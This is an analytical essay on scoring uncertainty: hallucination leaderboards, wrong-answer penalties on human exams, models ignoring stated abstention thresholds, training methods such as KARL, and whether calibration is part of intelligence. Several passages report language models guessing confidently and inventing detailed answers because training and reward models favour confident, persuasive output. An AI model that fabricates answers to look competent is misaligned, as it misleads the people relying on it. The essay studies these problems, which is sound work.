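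Kalai and colleagues argue that special tests of hallucination have little effect while the main leaderboards reward guessing. Since January 2026, Artificial Analysis has partly addressed this problem by including a hallucination rate in its Intelligence Index, one of those leaderboards. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* shows that the index combines nine benchmarks and now gives AA-Omniscience a weight of 15%, with 10 percentage points for accuracy and 5 for the hallucination rate. The index doesn't include AA-Omniscience's net score.

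This choice can lower a model's score when it gets more questions right and makes no new mistakes. Take a model that answers 79 of 100 questions correctly, gets 12 wrong and declines 9. It earns 7.90 points for accuracy and 2.14 for its hallucination rate of 57%, a total of 10.04 out of 15. Suppose it then correctly answers one of the questions it used to decline. Its 12 wrong answers are now out of 20 responses that aren't correct, instead of 21, so its hallucination rate rises to 60% and its total falls to 10.00. Its net score would have risen from 67 to 68.

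Comparisons of AI systems still give little weight to whether a model declines to answer when it is unsure. Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), discusses AA-Omniscience in its chapter on responsible AI. On the other question-and-answer test in the Intelligence Index, a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, models state their confidence but get credit only for their answers.

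### Stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes the original Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 expert-level questions. Each model gives an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. The testers calculate calibration error from the squared gaps between confidence and success, as in the earlier example of three people answering 200 questions, but then take the square root. Scale Labs, which runs a leaderboard for the test, stresses the importance of calibration error but ranks models by accuracy.

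The table shows some of Scale AI's February 2026 results, as reproduced in the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the confidence a model would have to state for every answer to produce the same calibration error.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Equivalent constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | **46%** | 50% | 96% |
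| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34% | **46%** | 80% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 32% | 49% | 81% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24% | 67% | 91% |
| Nova Pro | 4% | 80% | 84% |

These errors are very large. Gemini 3.1 Pro was wrong more than half the time, and its calibration error is as bad as if it had claimed 96% confidence in every answer. The differences between models are hard to interpret, because on a test this hard an overconfident model can reduce its calibration error just by getting more answers right. Claude Opus 4.6's error of 46% suggests much better calibration than Nova Pro's 80%, but two models with the same accuracy as these would produce the same errors if they claimed 80% and 84% confidence, respectively, in every answer, right or wrong.

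Mistakes in the answer key also make a model look overconfident when it is justifiably sure of a right answer. The research organisation FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the benchmark's team partly confirmed this.

Kalai and colleagues object that calibration error doesn't measure hallucination. A model that is always right but claims 0% confidence never hallucinates and has the worst possible calibration error. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* that o4-mini had a much lower calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam than earlier models. Yet on SimpleQA, it answered 97% of the questions and got most of them wrong. The two tests are different, but it seems that a model can report some doubt when asked for a confidence score and still almost never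 say "I don't know."

### Do the scores cause the guessing?

All of this shows that accuracy scores reward guessing, but not yet that they cause it. OpenAI concedes in its summary that "evaluations themselves do not directly cause hallucinations". A benchmark can affect a model only through what developers do with the results.

Ravikumar distinguishes the effects a scoring rule could have as a reward during training, as a basis for choosing which model to release, and in decisions about the finished product. The evidence is strongest for training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) trained several models with reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses so that they become more likely, and varied the reward for "I don't know". A moderate reward substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly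 in larger models. Because the experiment varied the reward directly, it is good evidence that a scoring rule used in training can produce or reduce guessing.

The habit also seems to spread beyond the tasks in training. Ravikumar describes work by Yin and colleagues in which training on school mathematics problems made models more likely to call software tools that weren't available, even though the training involved no tools. Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining when they should, though this is an average over only two pairs of models.

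Developers have a reason to use right-or-wrong rewards even if they never look at a leaderboard. A computer can check the answer to a mathematics problem instantly, while judging whether a model was right to be unsure is harder. Training rewards and benchmarks may resemble each other because right-or-wrong answers are easy to mark. If so, changing the leaderboards might not change how models are trained.

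The preferences of the people who judge answers may also encourage confident error. Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings, and *I-CALM* (2026) cites earlier studies in which this kind of training amplified overconfident language. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* describes a similar risk from reward models, programs that predict how highly people will rate an answer. If the program gives higher scores to long and confident answers, the chatbot learns to make up detailed ones. In that case the problem is that training rewards persuasion, and an error penalty on a factual benchmark would not fix it. Companies may also worry that customers will stop using a chatbot that often declines to answer.

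The effect of leaderboards on which models companies release is less clear. Companies that face the same leaderboards have made different choices. At the launch of AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis (2025) noted that Anthropic's models led because they gave few wrong answers, while OpenAI's and xAI's models did well because of their accuracy. OpenAI also released GPT-5-mini, which declined more than half the questions on SimpleQA and was less accurate than the older o4-mini. This suggests that accuracy scores alone did not decide the release.

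The lowest hallucination rate fell after the Intelligence Index began counting hallucinations, as Kalai and colleagues would predict. But developers were already trying to reduce hallucination, and the newer models differ from the older ones in many other ways, so nobody can tell how much of the fall was due to the change in the index.

A direct test would start with many versions of one model. One team would choose the most accurate version, and another would choose the version with the best score after penalties. If the first team's choice made more confident errors in use, the scoring rule would be the cause, since everything else was the same. The experiment with the consistency check comes close to this test, but for a single choice between two versions. Someone who chooses by accuracy between GPT-5 with and without the check gets 44% wrong answers instead of 14%. So selecting by accuracy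 would increase errors wherever developers do it, but none of these experiments can show how often they do.

Some guessing depends on the prompt alone. In *Know2Guess*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine fairly small models a mix of answerable questions and questions without a supported answer, such as ones about invented people. A model earns credit for answering the first kind correctly and for declining to answer the second. Rewording the prompt, without retraining, changed one model's score by as much as 16 percentage points.

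The results also suggest caution about rewarding abstention. Qwen3-8B declined every unanswerable question, but also 36% of the answerable ones. A simple program that looked only at letters and words could separate the two kinds of question almost perfectly, so a model might decline the right ones by responding to their phrasing rather than by detecting gaps in its knowledge.

### Users who state no threshold

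Open rubrics also have a weakness, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. Users rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers, so a test that states its penalty for wrong answers is fair but unlike most real conversations. A model could learn to be careful only when a question mentions a penalty. It would then score well at every threshold but keep guessing when no penalty is mentioned.

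Models need a default for these cases, and the right default depends on the question. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing a lift's capacity limit, and that overstating the limit is worse than making a small mistake while helping a student to study. They suggest that testers could leave the rule unstated and set each question's penalty according to the harm an error would do. The test would then measure whether a model can work out how much a mistake matters. However, someone would have to decide how many points to deduct for a wrong lift capacity, which is a problem that open rubrics avoid.

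Their scoring also has no category for a hedged answer such as "I would guess eight people, but check the sign." Someone standing in front of the lift may find that more useful than a plain answer or an abstention.

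## Whether penalties for wrong answers measure knowledge or willingness to gamble

Penalties for wrong answers are much older than AI benchmarks. For decades, until 2016, the SAT, an American college entrance exam, deducted a quarter of a point for each error. Critics of such penalties argue that two people who know the same things can get different scores because one is more willing to guess. Similarly, a language model may decline a question because of how the tester worded the instructions, regardless of its chance of being right.

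### The correction for guessing

The usual penalty comes from an estimate of luck. Suppose each question has k options, and a candidate who doesn't know the answer marks one at random. One guess in k is right, so each lucky guess comes with an average of k − 1 wrong ones. A tester who counts W wrong answers can therefore estimate that the candidate made W/(k − 1) lucky guesses, and subtract these from the number of right answers, R:

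corrected score = R − W/(k − 1)

With five options, as on the old SAT, each error costs a quarter of a point. A blind guess gains 1 point one time in five and loses a quarter of a point otherwise, which averages zero. But the formula assumes that people either know an answer or know nothing about it. Anyone who can rule out an option does better than break even:

| Options ruled out | Chance of being right | Average gain from guessing | Average gain over 20 questions |
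|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 25% | 1/16 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 33% | 1/6 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 50% | 3/8 | 7.50 |

A cautious candidate who can rule out one option on each of 20 questions but leaves them all blank scores, on average, 1.25 points lower than a candidate with the same knowledge who guesses among the remaining options. The standard deviation on 20 such guesses is about 2.4 points, so luck would often hide the difference between two candidates, but the loss would be visible in the average score of a large group of cautious people.

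The psychologists David Budescu and Maya Bar-Hillel (1993) show in *To Guess or Not to Guess* that for anyone who wants the highest expected score, answering is always at least as good as leaving a blank. A candidate must think the most promising of five options at least 20% likely to be right, so by their own estimate, guessing it never lowers their expected score. Yet exams with this penalty typically told candidates not to guess, which hurt those who obeyed. Budescu and Bar-Hillel also think it very hard to write good instructions for people who misjudge their chances or care about something besides the score. They recommend number-right scoring, under which nobody has a reason to leave a blank.

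Budescu and Bar-Hillel's argument relies on the candidate's own estimate, which can be wrong. If a wrong option is tempting, people who half know the subject may do worse than chance and would have done better to leave the question blank. So Budescu and Bar-Hillel call answering with partial knowledge "generally beneficial" rather than always beneficial.

The statistician Andrew Gelman has suggested giving credit for blanks instead of deducting points for errors. In the scheme that Gelman (2026) describes in *A better way to fill in those missing bubbles*, a blank earns what a random guess would earn on average, which is 1/k of a point. If a test has N questions and a candidate leaves O of them blank, then R + W + O = N, and a little algebra gives

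R + O/k = N/k + ((k − 1)/k) × (R − W/(k − 1))

The new score is a linear rescaling of the old corrected score, so both rank candidates in the same order. Gelman wants to spare students who run out of time from having to mark answers at random.

People may still respond differently to a credit for blanks than to a penalty for errors. Iriberri and Rey-Biel, in *Brave Boys and Play-It-Safe Girls*, studied about 10,000 mathematics tests in which a blank earned credit on half the questions. Girls left more of those questions blank than boys did, and this lowered their scores. Caution still affects the score when the penalty is presented as a reward.

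A larger credit for blanks can at least make blind guessing worse than leaving a blank. One of Gelman's readers mentions the American Mathematics Competitions, which give 6 points for a right answer, 1.5 for a blank and nothing for an error. With five options, a blind guess earns 1.2 points on average, and someone who can rule out one option breaks even by guessing. People with very little knowledge therefore no longer gain by guessing, but someone who can rule out two options still loses half a point on average by leaving a blank.

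The College Board (2014) described number-right scoring as a "simpler, more transparent model" when it announced the change to the SAT. Education Week (2014) reported that the aim was to remove "extraneous test-taking strategies", and that questions would have four options instead of five. The change removed one strategy but made another, marking unread questions at random, more valuable. A student who runs out of time with ten questions unread can now expect 2.5 points from random marks, while one who doesn't think to save the last few seconds for this gets none. Under the old rule, random marks were worth nothing on average, so the two students would have had the same expected score, as they would under Gelman's credit for blanks.

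### Who leaves questions blank

To separate knowledge from willingness to guess, a researcher has to find out what people would have answered on the questions they skipped. Baldiga did this in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* (2012) with 406 people and 20 four-option history questions from practice tests for the SAT's subject exams. Some participants lost a quarter of a point per error and others lost nothing. Even with the penalty, a blind guess gained 1/16 of a point on average, because the break-even deduction for four options is a third of a point. Anyone who wanted the best expected score should therefore have answered every question.

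Afterwards, the participants answered all 20 questions again with no blanks allowed and stated how likely each answer was to be right. They also accepted or declined 20 gambles that had the same payoffs as the questions but known odds.

When there was no penalty for wrong answers, all but one person answered every question. With the penalty, men left an average of 1.57 questions blank and women left 2.84. Women were about as confident as men who knew as much, but they turned down more of the risky gambles. According to the published 2014 version of *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, this difference in attitude to risk explains less than half of the gap in blanks. Baldiga suggests that the rest may have to do with how people think they ought to behave in a test, but the experiment couldn't show this.

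Each skipped question lowered a person's score by nearly a quarter of a point, as expected if people would have got almost 40% of the skipped questions right (0.4 − 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.25). Women scored nearly half a point lower on the 20-point test, or about a tenth of a standard deviation, than men who gave the same number of right answers when they had to answer every question.

These figures roughly suggest that the penalised score mostly measured knowledge rather than willingness to gamble. Among people who took the penalised test without hearing that the questions came from the SAT, the number of blanks had a standard deviation of about 4. A difference of that size corresponded to about one point, or a fifth of the standard deviation in scores, and part of it reflected ignorance rather than caution. However, caution lowers the same people's scores every time, unlike luck, which affects everyone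 equally in the long run.

Participants left fewer questions blank, an average of 1.6 instead of 2.9, when testers told them that the questions came from SAT practice tests and explained how colleges use the scores. The penalty and the questions were the same, so people's willingness to answer depends on how a tester describes the test as well as on the scoring rule.

Baldiga, who now publishes as Katherine Coffman, later found a similar pattern where the stakes were much higher. In *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap*, Coffman and Klinowski (2020) studied Chile's national university entrance exam before and after the country removed its penalty for errors. Women had skipped more questions than men, and this gap shrank after the change. Gaps in scores also narrowed, mainly among high performers. Because the exam changed for everyone at once, the study compares different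 years, and other changes could have affected the scores. It is hard to think of another reason for the sudden narrowing of the gap in skipped questions.

Saygin and Atwater (2021), in *Gender differences in leaving questions blank on high-stakes standardized tests*, found that women skipped significantly more questions than men in the quantitative track of Turkey's college entrance exam, but the difference wasn't significant in every part of the exam. Confidence in a particular subject probably matters too, because general timidity alone should have led women to skip more questions throughout.

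Perrone and Funk (2016), in *Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, randomly varied which microeconomics exam questions carried a penalty in a Spanish university course with more than 500 students. The penalties didn't harm women, who outscored men on both kinds of question and by a wider margin on those with a penalty. Attitudes to risk affected how many questions students answered but not their overall scores. Stronger students gained from the penalties, and more of the stronger students were women. A cautious group can therefore outscore a less cautious one under a penalty if its members know more.

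Penalties also reduce guessing, so luck affects the results less, a benefit that a comparison of men and women leaves out. Akyol, Key and Krishna, in *Hit or Miss*, estimated how students decide whether to answer in the Turkish exam. They found that women and high-ability students were more averse to risk, but this had only a small effect on scores, while the penalty made scores considerably more accurate. They conclude in favor of the penalty.

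I think this is right for an exam meant only to measure large differences in knowledge. It's less convincing for a competitive course, where a few points decide who gets in. In Baldiga's experiment, women ranked nearly five places lower than equally knowledgeable men who took the same version of the test.

Another remedy is to let candidates show partial knowledge without gambling on a single answer. In elimination testing, they cross out the options they believe are wrong and earn credit for each correct elimination. *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* reports that the share of students who left at least one question blank was on average 28.3% lower than under ordinary penalties. Students still have to decide whether to cross out options they are unsure about, so boldness can still affect the score, but less depends on each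 decision.

### Models that ignore the threshold

Baldiga's participants answered every question when errors carried no penalty and skipped some when errors lost them points. Small language models barely respond to the size of the penalty. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of its training) from four families of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Moon used the open rubrics that Kalai and colleagues had proposed, with the credit for abstaining equal to the threshold.

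In some runs, Moon added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The table shows the average share of 500 trivia questions that the checkpoints declined.

| | No rule stated | 50% threshold | 75% threshold | 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At the 75% threshold, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, although a higher threshold should make any model more cautious.

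Moon also checked whether each checkpoint's decisions were consistent. A model that follows the scoring rule and has a fixed estimate of its chances wouldn't, for example, decline a question at a 75% threshold but answer it at 90%. Without the extra line, checkpoints made inconsistent decisions between at least one pair of thresholds on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one checkpoint did so on 40%. Moon's design can't exclude the possibility that the stated threshold itself changes a model's estimate.

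Other changes of wording also mattered more than the threshold. With the threshold still at 75%, asking the models to reply in a few words lowered abstention to 9%, and stating the rule as points lost for errors gave 24%. Telling the models to say "I don't know" if they didn't know, with no threshold, gave 55%. So the line that produced 91% did more than permit abstention, though Moon can't tell whether the word "abstain" or the restriction on replies had the larger effect.

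The models can be partly defended, because a constant rate of abstention would be reasonable if they were less than 50% likely to be right about almost everything. With the extra line, the final version of one model, OLMo 3, abstained on 483 of the 500 questions, and its best guesses on those were right only 32% of the time. But that average can include many answers that are very likely to be right. When Moon used the checkpoints' own judgments of their answers to select the better ones, they could answer an average of 46% of the questions at the 50% threshold, and 71% of those answers were right.

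Poor self-knowledge isn't the whole explanation either. In another experiment, Moon showed each checkpoint one of its own answers, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. The model only had to compare that probability with the threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the average was 0.037. It rose to 0.182 when Moon left out the question and answer and posed the choice in the abstract.

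Larger models do somewhat better. Moon tested eight others with up to 32 billion parameters. With the extra line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed their abstention rates by −0.6 to 4.8 percentage points. Qwen3-14B responded to the threshold when Moon supplied the probability, scoring 0.46, but its abstention rate on real questions rose by only 3.4 points. At the 75% threshold, OLMo 2 32B scored better than a system that always abstains, which none of the 12 smaller checkpoints did.

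The leading commercial models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they still scored worse than a system that always abstains. Moon also describes work by Kumaran and colleagues in which large models became more cautious at higher thresholds but didn't follow them closely. GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. In a study by Wang and colleagues, abstention hardly changed with the stated penalty. Larger models seem to do better, but no model in these experiments followed the rule reliably.

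### Training on thresholds

Developers could train models to follow a stated threshold if they don't already. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on about 2,300 trivia questions, stating the rule with thresholds of 50% and 90%. In the training examples, the model answered only when a calibrated estimate of its chance of being right was above the threshold. Moon then tested it at thresholds it hadn't seen in training. At 30%, it answered 17% of the questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter threshold of 50%.

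A version trained at four thresholds did better. It answered 64% of questions at a threshold of 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%, and almost never made inconsistent decisions. But when Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words" before each question, it answered 93% of the questions. The model had learned something about thresholds, but an instruction about length could override it. The same kind of training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which scored higher than it would have by always abstaining, even at a threshold it hadn't seen, so these failures don't show that training can't work.

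Terven and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of examples to train Qwen3-14B at thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%, then tested it at 65% and 85%. In one version, the instructions stated different thresholds but the reward always used 75%, to test whether matching the reward to the stated threshold helped. They found no consistent gains from any of their changes to the training.

Training with a fixed penalty has a different problem, which *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls the "abstention trap". The model produces several responses to each question, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. Early on, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining always scores above the average in such a group, so the model becomes more likely to abstain on every question, including those it could have learned to answer. If it ends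 up abstaining every time, all its responses earn the same reward and it stops learning.

Gao and colleagues' remedy, KARL, makes the reward depend on what the model can do. If at least one response in a group is right, an abstention counts as badly as an error. If none is right, an abstention earns full credit. Training starts mostly with a simple reward for right answers and moves to the new reward later. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on a set of factual questions, with net scores per 100 questions calculated from the published rates:

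| | Right | Declined | Wrong | Net score, penalty of 1 | Net score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 | −127.2 |
| Reward for right answers only | **56.3%** | 0.0% | 43.7% | 12.6 | −74.8 |
| Fixed penalty for errors | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23.4 | **0.4** |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | **26.0** | −7.4 |

Gao and colleagues consider the model trained with a fixed penalty too cautious. They are right at a penalty of 1, where KARL scores higher, but above 1.5 the more cautious model does better. KARL's reward also encourages some guesses that are unlikely to be right. If the model makes eight attempts at a question and has a 20% chance on each, at least one will be right 83% of the time, and the training will then treat abstaining as a mistake. KARL therefore changes how willing the model is to gamble without removing that willingness.

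Moon also cites supporting work by Mohamadi and colleagues, who found that a single model responded only weakly to the penalty in its instructions, while separate models, each trained for one penalty, did well when the penalty was high. It seems easier to train a model to have a particular level of caution than to adjust its caution on request.

### Asking for confidence instead

Defenders of penalties can reply that testers should state the rule clearly, as open rubrics do. This removes one source of unfairness, because nobody has to guess the penalty for an error. But Baldiga's participants knew the exact penalty and still differed in how readily they answered, and Moon's models were given the threshold and mostly did not apply it.

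It would be better if the tester didn't leave candidates to decide whether to answer. Candidates would answer every question and state their confidence in each answer, and the tester would apply a confidence threshold afterwards. Certainty-based marking partly does this by asking students to choose among three levels of certainty.

Harrison, Ross and Swarthout (2024), in *Gender, Confidence, and the Mismeasure of Intelligence, Competitiveness and Literacy*, used a finer scale for Raven's matrices, a widely used intelligence test that asks people to choose the missing piece of a pattern from eight options. Students divided 80 tokens among the options to show how likely they thought each one was, and a proper scoring rule turned the tokens into money. Students earned $2 for putting all 80 on the right piece, nothing for putting all 80 on a wrong piece, and $1.13 for putting ten on each piece,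 whatever the answer. Women have tended to do worse than men on the ordinary version, but they did much better than men on this one.

When the tokens pay money, however, a student's answers can again depend on willingness to gamble. Suppose a student is 60% sure of one piece and has no opinion about the others. An honest division of the tokens pays about $1.82 if that piece is right and $0.73 if it is wrong, for an average of $1.38. A timid student might prefer to spread the tokens evenly for a certain $1.13, and would then appear to know nothing. Harrison and colleagues argue that ordinary levels of risk aversion distort the reports only slightly when there are this many options, but they accept that a very cautious student with a hunch could still spread the tokens evenly.

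Baldiga's experiment used a method that avoids this problem. A participant answers a question and states a confidence, r. A computer then draws a "robot" whose accuracy is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. If the robot's accuracy is below r, the participant's own answer counts, and otherwise the robot answers instead. If the participant's true chance of being right is p, the chance of ending up with a right answer is

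rp + (1 − r²)/2

The chance of getting credit is highest when r equals p. Someone with a 70% chance of being right gets credit 74.5% of the time by saying so, 72.5% by saying 50%, and 70% by claiming certainty. The only possible outcomes are credit and no credit, and there is no safe payment, so timid and bold people have the same reason to be honest. The method removes the effect of attitudes to risk, but it doesn't correct people's mistakes about their own chances. An overconfident person will sincerely report too high a number. Some people will also find the robots confusing.

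Language models don't need the robots, because a tester can check their stated confidence against an answer key and adjust it. Moon asked each checkpoint, in a fresh conversation, whether its answer was true, and used questions with known answers to convert the replies into realistic probabilities. A separate program then showed only the answers whose probability was above a set threshold. It let through 46% of the answers at a 50% threshold, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. Under this method, a stricter threshold can never let through more answers, so the inconsistent decisions disappear. At 50%, the method scored clearly better than letting the models decide with the "I abstain" line, but at the higher thresholds the difference was small or uncertain.

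The adjustment has to suit the questions. When Moon worked out the adjustment on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, with the threshold at 75%, the program let through 29% of the answers and scored worse than it would have by abstaining every time. The separate component that Terven and colleagues trained had the same weakness. Testing with this method on unfamiliar questions may therefore measure how well the adjustment carries over rather than what the model knows.

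Applying the threshold afterwards also changes what the test measures. It measures how well someone could separate a system's good answers from its bad ones, which matters to a company that can build such a filter into its product. Someone who uses the model without a filter needs to know whether it will decline to answer on its own, and to measure that, the tester has to let the model choose whether to answer.

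## Whether calibration belongs to intelligence or is a separate trait

When a tester asks people how confident they are and applies the threshold afterwards, their scores depend partly on how well they judge their own answers. That judgment may be another mental ability, in which case it belongs in an intelligence test. It may instead be a trait like optimism, or a habit of speech that people and machines can learn or lose.

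If calibration is an ability, it should correlate with other mental tests about as strongly as those tests correlate with one another, usually 0.45 to 0.50, and AI systems that get better at everything else should also become better calibrated. If it is a trait or a habit, people who are very confident on one test should be very confident on others regardless of how much they know, and training should be able to change their calibration without teaching them anything about the subject. *Metacognitive monitoring and metacognitive strategies of gifted and average children* favors a compromise, the "mixed model", in which intelligence and metacognition overlap but correlate only weakly or moderately.

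### A factor for confidence

The best-known evidence that calibration is a separate trait comes from a group of psychologists around Lazar Stankov at the University of Sydney. In *The Role of Individual Differences in the Accuracy of Confidence Judgments*, Pallier, Wilkinson and colleagues (2002) tested 520 US Air Force recruits on vocabulary, general knowledge, visual puzzles and Raven's matrices. Each of the four areas had a multiple-choice test and an open-ended one, and the recruits rated their confidence after every answer.

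Recruits who were confident on one test tended to be confident on the others, with correlations from 0.21 to 0.72. In a factor analysis, all eight sets of confidence ratings loaded on a single factor, and none of the test scores did. The ratings also loaded on the ability that each test measured, so they partly reflected what the recruits knew. In a second study, 107 students did a wider range of tasks, such as comparing the lengths of lines and telling smells apart. A confidence factor appeared again and covered every task but one.

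Ability was less related to overconfidence, which is average confidence minus the share of right answers. By this definition, anyone who is unlucky on a test will look more overconfident on it. Accuracy and overconfidence correlated at −0.46 on the multiple-choice tests. To avoid this problem, Pallier and colleagues compared accuracy in one format with overconfidence in the other, and the correlations shrank to −0.13 and −0.23. Confidence in one format correlated with overconfidence in the other at 0.55 and 0.35.

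Measurement noise weakens all these correlations. Between the two formats, overconfidence scores correlated at 0.66 and accuracy scores at 0.70. Using those figures, the standard correction for noise strengthens the correlations between ability and overconfidence to about −0.19 and −0.34. Both are still weaker than the usual uncorrected correlation between two mental tests.

These results concern how confident people are in general, not their resolution, which is how closely their confidence follows their success. *Metacognitive Ability and the Precision of Confidence* reports that people's resolution correlated at 0.40 between a general knowledge task and a memory task, but at only −0.06 and 0.15 with their success on each task. Resolution therefore carries over between tasks, as an ability should, but it seems to have little to do with getting the answers right.

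### Tests and questionnaires

In a 2018 meta-analysis of 149 samples, Ohtani and Hisasaka found that metacognition correlated only weakly with intelligence and still predicted academic performance after they controlled for intelligence. This fits the mixed model, but metacognition is much broader than calibration, since it also includes planning, checking one's work and choosing how to study.

The result also depended on how researchers measured metacognition. *Performance-based metacognitive tests versus self-report* (De Araujo, Gomes and Jelihovschi, 2025) notes that the meta-analysis found a correlation between metacognition and academic performance of 0.53 when metacognition was measured by a task, but 0.19 when it was measured by a self-report questionnaire.

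Questionnaires about self-knowledge mostly measure confidence, and may even rank people in the wrong order. Double (2025), in *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false*, asked 179 people to agree or disagree with statements such as "I tend to be accurate in my self-assessments". They had also rated their confidence while judging which of two boxes held more dots, and 87 had done so on Raven's matrices. People who described themselves as good judges of their own performance tended to be worse at it, because they were more confident and got fewer answers right.

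Tasks have the opposite problem, since they may measure ordinary ability rather than a separate trait. De Araujo and colleagues gave 264 Brazilian students and graduates a test in which they choose sentences for a text, judge whether they chose correctly, and look for mistakes in someone else's version. The general score predicted results on the national university entrance exam, with a standardised coefficient of 0.47. But finding mistakes in a text also tests reading and reasoning. A separate factor for participants' judgments of their own answers, the part closest to calibration, did not predict the exam results.

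### Forecasts and life expectancy

Results from forecasting tournaments seem to support the view that calibration is part of intelligence. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) studied 743 people who made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 political and economic events over two years. People who scored higher on reasoning tests had better Brier scores. The correlation was about 0.23 for Raven's matrices, compared with 0.49 for how often people updated their forecasts. The forecasters were more intelligent than average, and their narrower range of intelligence probably lowered the correlation for Raven's.

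But Brier scores reward knowledge and resolution as well as calibration. The tournament therefore shows that intelligence helps people make good forecasts, without showing that it makes their confidence match how often they are right.

In *IQ, Genes, and Miscalibrated Expectations* (2025), the economist Chris Dawson used a survey in which 3,946 people in England aged over 50 estimated their chances of living to a given age. People with higher IQs made smaller and less erratic errors. According to NDTV's *Shocking link found between low IQ and bad life choices*, the errors of the lowest 2.5% by IQ were more than twice as large as those of the top 2.5%.

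Dawson also used genetic variants linked to IQ. Parents pass on their variants more or less at random, so comparing people with different variants is a little like running an experiment. The comparison supported the same conclusion, which makes it more likely that IQ itself matters. But variants linked to IQ may also affect schooling or health, and could influence people's expectations that way.

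Dawson measured error as the gap between a person's estimate of their lifespan and the figure in national life tables, according to PsyPost's *People with higher intelligence make more accurate predictions about their lifespan*. By this standard, a man with a serious illness who rightly expects to die early would be badly wrong. Knowing roughly how long people live is also general knowledge, which people with high IQs tend to have more of.

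*Looking on the (B)right side of life* (2023), an earlier study, compares what 36,312 people in the UK expected to happen to their finances with what then happened, so it doesn't rely on life tables. Those with the highest cognitive ability were about 22% more likely to be realistic than those with the lowest, and about 35% less likely to be too optimistic. But they were also about 53% more likely to be too pessimistic. If ability simply improved calibration, both kinds of error should have been rarer, so some of the effect looks more like a general shift towards caution.

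### Overconfident experts

Son and Hausman (2024), in *A Special Issue Introduction*, argue against treating metacognition as a kind of intelligence or a sign of it. Overconfidence is common among able people, including tournament chess players who have had years of feedback about their strength. People with depression are less overconfident than others, but nobody thinks depression makes them more intelligent. An inaccurate view of oneself can also be useful, since people who overestimate their chances in business are more likely to start a company.

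The example of depression is weaker evidence than it appears that calibration is a separate trait. Illness, tiredness and lack of effort also affect scores on ordinary intelligence tests, and psychologists don't conclude that those tests measure something else. Depression may also lower people's confidence in everything by a similar amount, which would reduce their overconfidence without helping them tell good answers from bad ones. The chess players are a better example because they are skilled at a demanding game and get clear feedback, yet still misjudge their own ability.

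Harrison and colleagues, by contrast, think a measure of intelligence should include how confident people are in each possible answer, because people act on their degrees of confidence and an ordinary score records only the answer they favour most. They also argue that doubt can be useful because it prompts a person to look something up or ask an expert. This is an argument about what a test should measure, so low correlations can't refute it. But they also want to measure people's "willingness to express that confidence", which sounds more like a disposition than an ability.

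### What training changes

If calibration is partly a habit, people should be able to improve it quickly. In 1980, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff had volunteers state their confidence in 200 answers per session for 11 sessions, with detailed feedback after each session. The volunteers became much better calibrated, and nearly all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to some similar tasks and not at all to two others.

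In a 2000 experiment on art history, Eric Stone and Ryan Opel gave some participants feedback on how well their confidence matched their success. This improved their calibration but not their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Other participants learned about the art itself, which improved that ability but not their calibration. This is good evidence that calibration can change while knowledge stays fixed.

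Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, tested training on a larger scale, over four years of forecasting tournaments. People randomly assigned to training that took less than an hour had Brier scores 6 to 11% better than the control group's. The course explained how to start from the frequency of similar events, when to update a forecast and how calibration differs from resolution. In later years it also taught some political science, so part of the gain may have come from knowledge.

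Cognitive ability and practice improved the forecasts too, and their effects were largely independent. An hour's training probably wouldn't raise someone's score much on an unfamiliar reasoning test, so forecasting skill seems easier to teach than general intelligence. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) similarly concludes that the best forecasters are "partly discovered and partly created".

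### The hard-easy effect

People tend to be overconfident on hard sets of questions and less so, or even underconfident, on easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect. It makes people's calibration difficult to compare, because the same test is easier for someone who knows more.

Suppose that two people have only a vague idea of how hard a test is, and each states a confidence halfway between 70% and their true chance of being right:

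| | Right | Stated confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker person, easier test | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| Stronger person, easier test | 90% | 80% | −10 points |
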